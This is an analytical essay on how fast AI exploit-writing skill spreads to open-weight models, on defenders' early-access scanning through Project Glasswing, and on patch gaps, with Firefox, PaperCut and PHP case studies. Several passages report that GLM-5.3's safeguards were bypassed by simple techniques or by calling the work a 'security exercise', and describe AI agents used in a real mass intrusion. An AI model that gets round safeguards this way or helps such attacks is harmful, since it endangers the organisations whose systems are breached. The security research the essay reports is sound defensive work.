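For a few months, Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model at writing exploits. AISI cautioned in July that its lag figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. GLM-5.3 came close within weeks. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reproduces Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. If those are percentages of the same 16 stages, Mythos Preview scored about 60, and Z.ai closed most of a 35-point gap in ten weeks. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports similar results from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so a model that roughly matched it reached the public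 in less than five months.

GLM-5.3 had no lag in finding known flaws. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 84.5 on the CyberGym test, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did much worse at long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed only three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. If a freeze came now, the general public could find flaws about as well as the leading companies' customers, but would have to wait longer for models that can take over a whole network unaided.

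The final lag might differ from earlier ones. Followers should find it easier to catch up once the leaders stopped advancing. But a plateau caused by a shortage of data or energy could stop them below the leaders' level, and an agreed halt could include a ban on publishing models above some threshold. Either could stretch the lag to years. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change, and its figures cover only cyber skills, so they do not apply to biology, where open tools raise separate questions.

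Hardware also limits who can run a published model. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for running GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware barrier brutal. That would stop a teenager with a gaming computer, though probably not a criminal group that can rent a server.

### The falling price of the same task

AISI also compared prices, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which makes the comparisons unusually clean. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

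These are advertised prices, so part of the difference is the closed developer's profit margin, and the cost of computing has probably fallen less than the price. The comparison also includes only tasks that both models completed on every attempt. On the harder simulated network, a full run cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The price of each attempt affects which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack succeeds once in a hundred tries and computing is the only expense. At $85 a try, the attacker needs to take more than $8,500 from each successful attack to make a profit. At $1.19 a try, the threshold falls to $119. A real criminal has other costs, such as moving stolen money, and those would not fall with the price of computing. Difficult work also remains fairly expensive. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the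 patch gap* (Lee, 2026) put the cost of using GLM-5.3 to build working Firefox exploits at roughly $1,000 per browser release.

In a freeze, competition between companies that host open-weight models would keep pushing prices toward the cost of computing, which would also fall. If chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every two years, better hardware alone would cut the price of an $85 run to about $15 in five years, for defenders as well as attackers.

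### Getting more from an unchanged model

Rescorla warns that people are far from finished exploring current models. A developer can connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, and each tool comes with instructions the model can read. Rescorla therefore expects existing models to manage many new tasks once somebody gives them suitable tools and directions. This doesn't require retraining the model, though fine-tuning also costs little compared with the original training.

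Letting a model work for longer can greatly improve its hacking performance. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by the length of the hacking tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to Clark's *Import AI 452*, the researchers built a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate the times. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), its score rose to 10.5 hours.

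The best models' scores had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months of progress at the frontier, but the extra budget produced the same gain without any change to the model. Some of the gain must be luck, because the model retried the tasks it had failed but not the ones it had passed.

Results on ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, suggest a limit to what extra computing time can do. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded 105 times with two hours per task and 130 times with six, while GLM-5.2 rose from 29 to 39. Tripling the time gave the older model about a third more successes but still left it far below the newer model's two-hour score. More computing time can make up for a weaker model on some tasks but barely helps on others, so nobody can say how much attack skill would remain to be discovered after a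 freeze.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner proposes treating the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies there. A fixed capability gets cheaper, and Toner writes that the hardware it requires often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop in only a couple of years.

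If AI capability stopped advancing, attackers would still get a model as capable as the last frontier model after some lag. A system would be exposed from then until defenders had protected it against that model, or never exposed if they finished first. While capability is advancing, each new frontier model can expose the system again, but in a freeze this can happen only once. After the lag, restricting access to the original model would protect hardly anyone because attackers would have a substitute, but they also wouldn't get a stronger one.

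The following table uses invented values for D, chosen to show how much depends on the kind of system.

| System | D | Exposed if L is 6 months | Exposed if L is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself weekly | 1 month | never | never |
| Company server whose owner tests every patch | 9 months | 3 months | never |
| Equipment replaced every ten years | up to 10 years | up to 9.5 years | up to 9 years |

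A browser maker could issue 26 weekly updates during a six-month lag. If owners of industrial equipment replace a tenth of it every year, only 5% will be new when the lag ends, or 10% if the lag is twice as long. An industry commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expected cheap open-weight models to do the most damage to this kind of equipment, including old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, because owners often don't know what they have and rarely patch it.

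Restricting access therefore helps most with systems that take somewhat longer to protect than the lag allows. It makes little difference to a browser that will be protected in time anyway or a factory that will take years to protect. The factory benefits from the freeze itself, because its designers know what they have to defend against. While models keep improving, attackers may use a 2037 model against a controller installed in 2027, and the designers cannot test for that in advance. In a freeze, they can test the controller against the strongest model attackers will ever have and expect it to remain about as safe for its whole working life.

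New elicitation methods are the main exception. Toner worried that somebody might develop techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would have almost no time to prepare. If a researcher published a better way to run GLM-5.3, everyone with a copy could use it that day, and Z.ai could not block it.

In a release halt, the lag might also run out more than once, because each theft or leak of a stronger private model could expose defenders to capabilities they had not faced before.

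### Should anyone restrict open weights?

People who disagree about open-weight models agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Toner accepts that misuse could be catastrophic and supports delaying releases to give defenders time. But Toner rejects the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding parameters and adding safeguards. Enforcement has to reach smaller and smaller users as the computing needed for a given capability falls.

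Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, so they expect any ban to need increasingly intrusive powers, such as licenses for model releases. They also call a ban brittle, because if society relies on it alone and somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, every unprepared organization becomes vulnerable at once. They prefer resilience, which for cybersecurity means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their weaknesses, whatever tools attackers use.

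Kapoor and Narayanan's historical evidence is that fuzzers and similar tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws for years and have been free to download, yet they became mainly defensive tools. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because language models may not run out of new flaws as quickly as fuzzers do. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites for a time in the early internet, that restricting access may help in the short run, and that American governments have not been good at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

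Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. The delay was a deliberate but very short adaptation buffer. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that strong defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers approved by a few closed-model companies. Critics replied that safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

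Anthropic's evidence supports the critics' view of the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a competing closed model, but AISI had also found that safeguards did little to restrict recent open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities could help defenders too.

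Whether the release did much harm is a separate question. A few weeks after it, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had come out as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, followed. At the end of that month, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He still expected attacks to grow faster rather than suddenly change in kind, and noted that finding an exploit is only one step in harming somebody. But he conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit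 to people who had predicted a period of instability.

Lambert's reassessment does not address a weakness in his original inference. GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, after selected defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool without that head start for defenders, so a quiet September is weak evidence about what an April release would have done. September was also a short test, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool, just as companies do. Still, predictions of immediate disaster look worse than Lambert's. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", but a roughly comparable model had been public for two months by the time Lambert wrote his reassessment.

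Restricting open releases would help defenders less in a freeze. A rule that delays open releases by six months gives defenders a head start on every new capability while models keep improving, but in a freeze it gives them only one, on the last frontier model. After that, the rule mostly keeps good tools from small defenders who can't get access to closed models. The case for a delay is strongest at the start of the freeze, when defenders can still use the time and a mistaken delay is easy to correct by publishing later. A permanent ban would have to hold while the cost of training an equivalent model kept falling. If that cost fell as fast as in the earlier image-recognition example, then after five years regulators who began by monitoring a handful of companies would have to monitor anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars and the right skills.

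## Have defenders with early access found and fixed flaws first?

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a test of what defenders do with a head start. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also got access. They could scan their own code and open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on June 2. In October the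 members moved into a broader program for vetted security professionals.

Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their lead began around March. It roughly ended on August 28, when Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3. The period resembles the diffusion lag at the start of a freeze, though imperfectly, because the partners include some of the world's richest software companies and newer models kept coming out while they worked.

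Defenders with early access have found many flaws. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026), a progress report from May 22, says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But these figures count flaws found, not flaws fixed, and they come from the company that makes the model.

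### A comparison with firms that had no access

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, independently tested whether early access improved security. The study covers all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 in the CVE List, a public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk matched each flaw to the firm whose product it affects. For flaws known to have been attacked, Mosk took the date of the first report from two catalogs, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

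Comparing the partners before and after April would not be enough, because disclosures were rising elsewhere too. Mosk therefore compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. They make similar products and could use Chinese AI models, which were weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. The comparison covers six months on each side of the launch and measures how much more one group changed than the other:

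log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all of them at once. Mosk estimated β, the remaining difference, at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The partners had averaged 29 disclosures a month per firm before the launch, so the increase was about 36 a month per firm.

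The result held up in most of Mosk's checks. The effect disappeared when the launch was falsely dated a year earlier, as it should. Leaving out the partners one at a time changed the estimate little, and allowing the partners their own upward trend lowered it only to 0.687. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not just publishing a backlog of old reports. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those of flaws that crash the program.

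China's disclosure rules could have distorted the comparison. Chinese firms must report flaws to a ministry within two days and may not share the details with most foreign organizations. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and the partners would have looked better by comparison even if early access had not helped them. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and outside researchers kept reporting flaws in Chinese products.

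The estimated increase is much smaller when the partners are compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at the launch. Relative to those firms, the partners' disclosures rose by about 40%, though this estimate is less certain. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined in June. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later, so the two estimates are compatible.

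But the later months are the hardest to attribute to Mythos Preview alone, because by then American firms could buy other, newer models and Chinese firms could not. The partners' own security teams found eight times as many flaws as before, but this accounted for only about a third of the total rise. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, reported about three times as many flaws in the partners' products as before. So the 120% is better read as the combined effect of Mythos Preview and whatever else changed for large American firms in 2026.

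Most of these extra outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. The established researchers seem to have moved to other code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there than would be expected from researchers without that history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. If this holds up, early access for big companies also helped smaller ones a little, because human experts turned to their code. However, the numbers are small (about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical such researcher), and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

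### Did the fixes keep up?

Mosk checked whether the surge in discoveries slowed repairs by looking at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and records the dates. Relative to other makers, the partners took no longer to fix these flaws than before the launch, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Even before the launch, the partners had fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a partner's published flaw.

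Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, but Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws found in the program's first month. The two figures cover different groups of organizations, and companies normally keep a flaw secret until they have a patch. Still, the gap is large enough that many firms may have been finding flaws faster than they could fix them, and a study of published flaws would miss that backlog.

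### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the partners disclosed many more flaws that attackers did not exploit.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the partners together disclose 340 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. That 6.5 was the actual average both before and after the launch. If scanning then finds two-thirds more flaws and attackers use none of the additional ones, the share drops to 1.1% even though attackers exploit just as many flaws as before. Mosk estimates a steeper fall relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, from 1.9% to about 0.6%, but the margin of error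 is about a percentage point either way, so dilution alone could explain it.

Defenders learn of many zero-days by catching attackers using them. Flaws found by scanning code are not discovered that way, so adding thousands of them to the catalog almost inevitably lowers the proportion that attackers were already using.

The number of zero-days in the partners' products stayed at about four a month, though it should have fallen if early access had deprived attackers of flaws to exploit. Mosk notes that, before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so a benefit might appear only later. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but there are too few cases to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Mosk calls the falling share "suggestive rather than established". The abstract's bolder conclusion, that frontier AI helped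 defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", is true, but mostly because attackers were not exploiting those flaws anyway.

It is still mildly reassuring that attackers had more flaws to exploit and left the new ones alone. A scoring system that security teams use to predict attacks rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Researchers also kept publishing exploit code for them, at a pace that roughly matched disclosures in Mosk's non-Chinese comparison. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws.

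Cheap models could ease that limit. Mosk's exploitation data end on October 28, only two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Fixing a flaw that no attacker knows about cannot reduce attacks today. The benefit comes when attackers get a similar model, search the same code and no longer find the flaw, provided that users have installed the patch. Mosk's data do not show whether they have. Judging Glasswing properly will require attack records from 2027.

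### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

Firefox provides the best-documented before-and-after comparison of a partner's code. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine the browser and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The bugs Mozilla then fixed included 22 security flaws. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed the 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

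Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Firefox runs websites in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs further flaws to escape it and take over the browser. Several of the flaws found were sandbox escapes, which older automated tools rarely catch. One bug Mozilla described was 20 years old.

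Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla changed its methods as well as its model between the two counts, so some of the jump from 22 to 271 came from better elicitation. After February, its engineers built a system that assigned copies of a model to individual files and required each copy to produce a working test that triggered the suspected bug. This filtered out most of the plausible but false claims that had made earlier AI reports a nuisance. Before switching models, Mozilla had already used this system with Opus 4.6 to find an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws.

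Neither of Mozilla's posts gives results for a repeat scan, so they do not test Bobby Holley's claim that the defects are finite. Mozilla's published monthly totals peak in April, the last month covered, so they cannot show whether a decline followed. In May its engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of the browser's latent bugs and were still scanning selected areas. They also planned to scan each code change as it came in.

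Repeated scans of the data-transfer program curl give a small hint of what a second look might find. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls that an early Mythos Preview scan of curl produced five reports, only one of them a real vulnerability. By November 6 curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Stenberg's tally for the 34 published by then: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. Scanning was still finding real flaws, but none confirmed so far was serious. The model and the filtering may have differed between the rounds, so this is only anecdotal evidence about whether the flaws are running out.

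### The repair queue in open-source software

Mozilla could assign 100 people to its backlog. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and the evidence from those projects is much worse for defenders.

Anthropic has been scanning open-source projects itself, more than 1,000 of them by May, and reporting what it finds to their maintainers. It records part of this work in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the November 2 version. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings by then but had entered only 7,349 in the ledger. Poireault breaks down those 7,349 as follows.

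| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the count, noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic's total had grown by almost 12,000 findings.

The ledger makes repair look slower than it is. In a September review, Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched when the ledger showed 202. By late November Anthropic's figure was 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). At least 2,770 of the 4,866 open reports had entered the ledger after Garrity's September count, so some maintainers may have had little time to respond. KIberblick's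 *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger covers only open-source findings. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, so the 217 is weak evidence about Glasswing as a whole.

Patching has been slow even by the better figures. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 in just under three months, about 75 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about five years to clear the remaining 4,458. They may well speed up, but the estimate leaves out more than 30,000 findings that Anthropic has not yet entered in the ledger. For open-source software, the head start was too short. When GLM-5.3 became available to everyone, Anthropic had around 26,000 findings and maintainers had patched a few hundred of them.

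People are the bottleneck at several stages. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that staff and contractors had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. In earlier checks of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were that severe. Maintainers have judged the flaws less severe; among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Each exaggerated rating takes up a volunteer's time. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some were asking Anthropic to slow down.

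Anthropic's new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This gets reports out faster, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

Organizations fix flaws much faster when they scan their own code. Anthropic's May report says that business customers using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own software rather than waiting for volunteers. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. The contrast with the ledger suggests that staffing and control over the code matter more at this stage than having the best model.

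Delay becomes more dangerous as more people get capable models. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing the flaws first. Criminals might also find flaws first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the new deadlines apply from 2027 and reflect the growing chance of rediscovery. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers may learn about a flaw that has no patch.

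Anthropic's open-source work accounts for a small share of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs by November 9 and could trace 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Garrity takes these figures as a sign that the danger was overstated, and they do count against the most alarming predictions. But they cover only published flaws, and most of the flaws Anthropic found are still unpublished.

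### Can models write the patches?

If human labor is holding up repairs, the obvious remedy is to let models do more of them. Researchers have been working toward this for a decade. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge for automated hacking and defense in 2016. The 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge rewarded systems for patching flaws as well as finding them.

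*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study from the password-manager company 1Password by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, suggests that the public models of mid-2026 still could not write difficult patches. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. All six had become public between late March and mid-May, recently enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Depending on the run, a model had one attempt, could revise its patch after an automatic check, or could explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, including how complete and accurate the information about the flaw was.

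A patch succeeded if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models graded each patch, and the researchers averaged the grades and reviewed disagreements themselves. They excluded runs in which a model tried to look up the official fix. Before starting, they expected the models to fail or create new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The results were worse than that, and both models had a low success rate. The models often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Sometimes they fixed the flaw but subtly changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that a highly automated repair system was more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix it.

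The researchers picked flaws whose official fixes were complicated, so the results are weak evidence about simple bugs, which models may handle well. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. But these failures are a particular problem for a plan to clear thousands of reports quickly. When a patch passes its tests but leaves the flaw open, the report leaves the queue and the maintainer stops looking, while an attacker with the same model can keep searching. If models stopped improving at this level, defenders would need better tests and more engineers who know the code, and they could start hiring and training those engineers without waiting for another model.

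## Do fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaws?

A patch goes through several stages before it protects anyone. In an open-source project such as Firefox, a developer adds the fix to the project's public code. The maker then tests the changed program and releases an update. Each user's computer downloads the update, or an administrator checks that it breaks nothing and installs it. Many programs also keep running the old version until they restart, so someone who leaves a browser open for two weeks can have the update on disk and still be vulnerable.

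The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. During that time, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. A fix may change only ten lines in a program of several million, and an attacker who compares the old and new code only has to work out what the change prevents. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. As Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) note in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn from fixes to Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private.

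How long a user is exposed to an attack built from the fix depends on three delays:

exposure = max(0, R + I − E)

R is the time from publishing the fix to releasing the update, I is the time from release to installation and restart, and E is the time an attacker needs to turn the fix into an exploit. The table uses invented values for R + I.

| System | R + I | E = 50 days | E = 2 days | E = 4 hours |
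|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly updates | 8 days | none | 6 days | 7.8 days |
| Server patched within two weeks | 14 days | none | 12 days | 13.8 days |
| Neglected machine | 100 days | 50 days | 98 days | 99.8 days |

The typical time to an exploit was 50 days in Lohn and Jackson's older data, while attackers and researchers using AI in 2026 achieved times of about two days and about four hours. The drop from 50 days to two exposes the browser and the well-run server for the first time, but a further drop to four hours adds less than two days to anyone's exposure. For flaws that today's models can exploit, AI has therefore done most of the damage it can do by speeding up attackers, and defenders' own delays account for nearly all the remaining exposure. Better models would matter more for flaws that today's models cannot exploit.

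### Six Firefox releases for $1,000 each

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with no special access could use the patch gap. They gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had to produce a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

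GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The same access would let an attacker steal saved passwords and log in to some of the victim's accounts, but not take full control of the computer. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

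The $1,000 is the price of one more attack after somebody has done the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 per release over six releases. A criminal group that did the same preparation and attacked every weekly release for a year would spend roughly $3,000 per release, including computing. If somebody shared the finished setup, the next group would pay little more than $1,000 per attack.

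The experiment measured more than the patch gap, because against the most recent versions the model had to combine the published fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on October 27 in Firefox 159. They expect the patch to make later attacks harder. Repeating the experiment on newer versions would show how much of the six-out-of-six result depended on one shared weakness.

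Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Their example of such a model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out days after they published. In a freeze, Chrome's safety would depend on whether the attacks failed because the last models were not capable enough or only because of how Epoch used one of them.

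Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between offense and defense. They are right not to, since they measured the attacker's costs in a laboratory and not how many people a criminal could lure to the page or how soon somebody would notice. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, get them to users faster, and avoid publishing together fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which may not be fast enough against an exploit that takes two days to develop. If Mozilla hid each fix until release day, R would fall to zero, and a browser that updated and restarted within a day would be safe from such an exploit.

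### PaperCut: 440 systems in two days

Epoch attacked only its own test machines, but a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing, had real victims. PaperCut issued emergency patches on August 27, 2026, for flaws that, according to SC Media, attackers were already using. Another campaign began four days later. GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute.

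| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the old and fixed versions of the program |
| August 31, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organization in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | Full administrative control of that organization's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts, reaching 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in an hour |
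| September 1, 23:12 | More than 223 systems compromised |
| September 2, 15:45 | Last break-in, for a total of at least 440 systems |

GreyNoise identified 395 organizations in 48 countries among the owners of the 440 systems, but could not identify the rest. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used hundreds of AI agents running on a DeepSeek model connected to Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. GreyNoise does not specify which DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek's models have trailed the frontier. Attackers would therefore still have the tools to repeat this campaign after a freeze.

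Every victim could have installed the patch before the attacker started work. But the mass campaign began less than five days after the patch came out and was over within a week, so an administrator who always installed updates within two weeks could still have been too late.

Most of the break-ins stopped at an early stage. GreyNoise saw the attacker take full administrative control of a network at only 12 organizations, about 3% of those it identified. The 3% is not a success rate, because the attacker never followed up on many of the others. Gaining full control took between five minutes and two hours 24 minutes. GreyNoise also found that ordinary precautions helped. A Cloudflare filter stopped at least one attack, and one of the attacker's routes to full control worked only where the victim had never fixed flaws catalogued in 2021.

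It is hard to say how much AI added. Criminals used scripts to break into hundreds of servers at once long before language models, and GreyNoise notes that earlier PaperCut intrusions had led to extortion. The short preparation time stands out, since the attacker went from an empty workspace to a working attack on a real victim in under four hours. The agents also repaired a fault in their own tools while the campaign was running. GreyNoise did not know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, so the final harm could be much larger or smaller than the number of break-ins suggests.

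### PHP2Shell: early attempts, few break-ins

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI.

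Other projects probably have similar bugs on file, which maintainers set aside because an attack seemed impractical. That judgment depends on how good attackers are, so it can go out of date as models improve. If models stopped improving, maintainers could review their old bug reports with the best available model and expect most of their decisions to hold, unless someone found a much better way to use that model.

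Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on October 21. Those hosts could install the fixes before they were public, rather than afterward as usual, which closes the patch gap for the sites they host.

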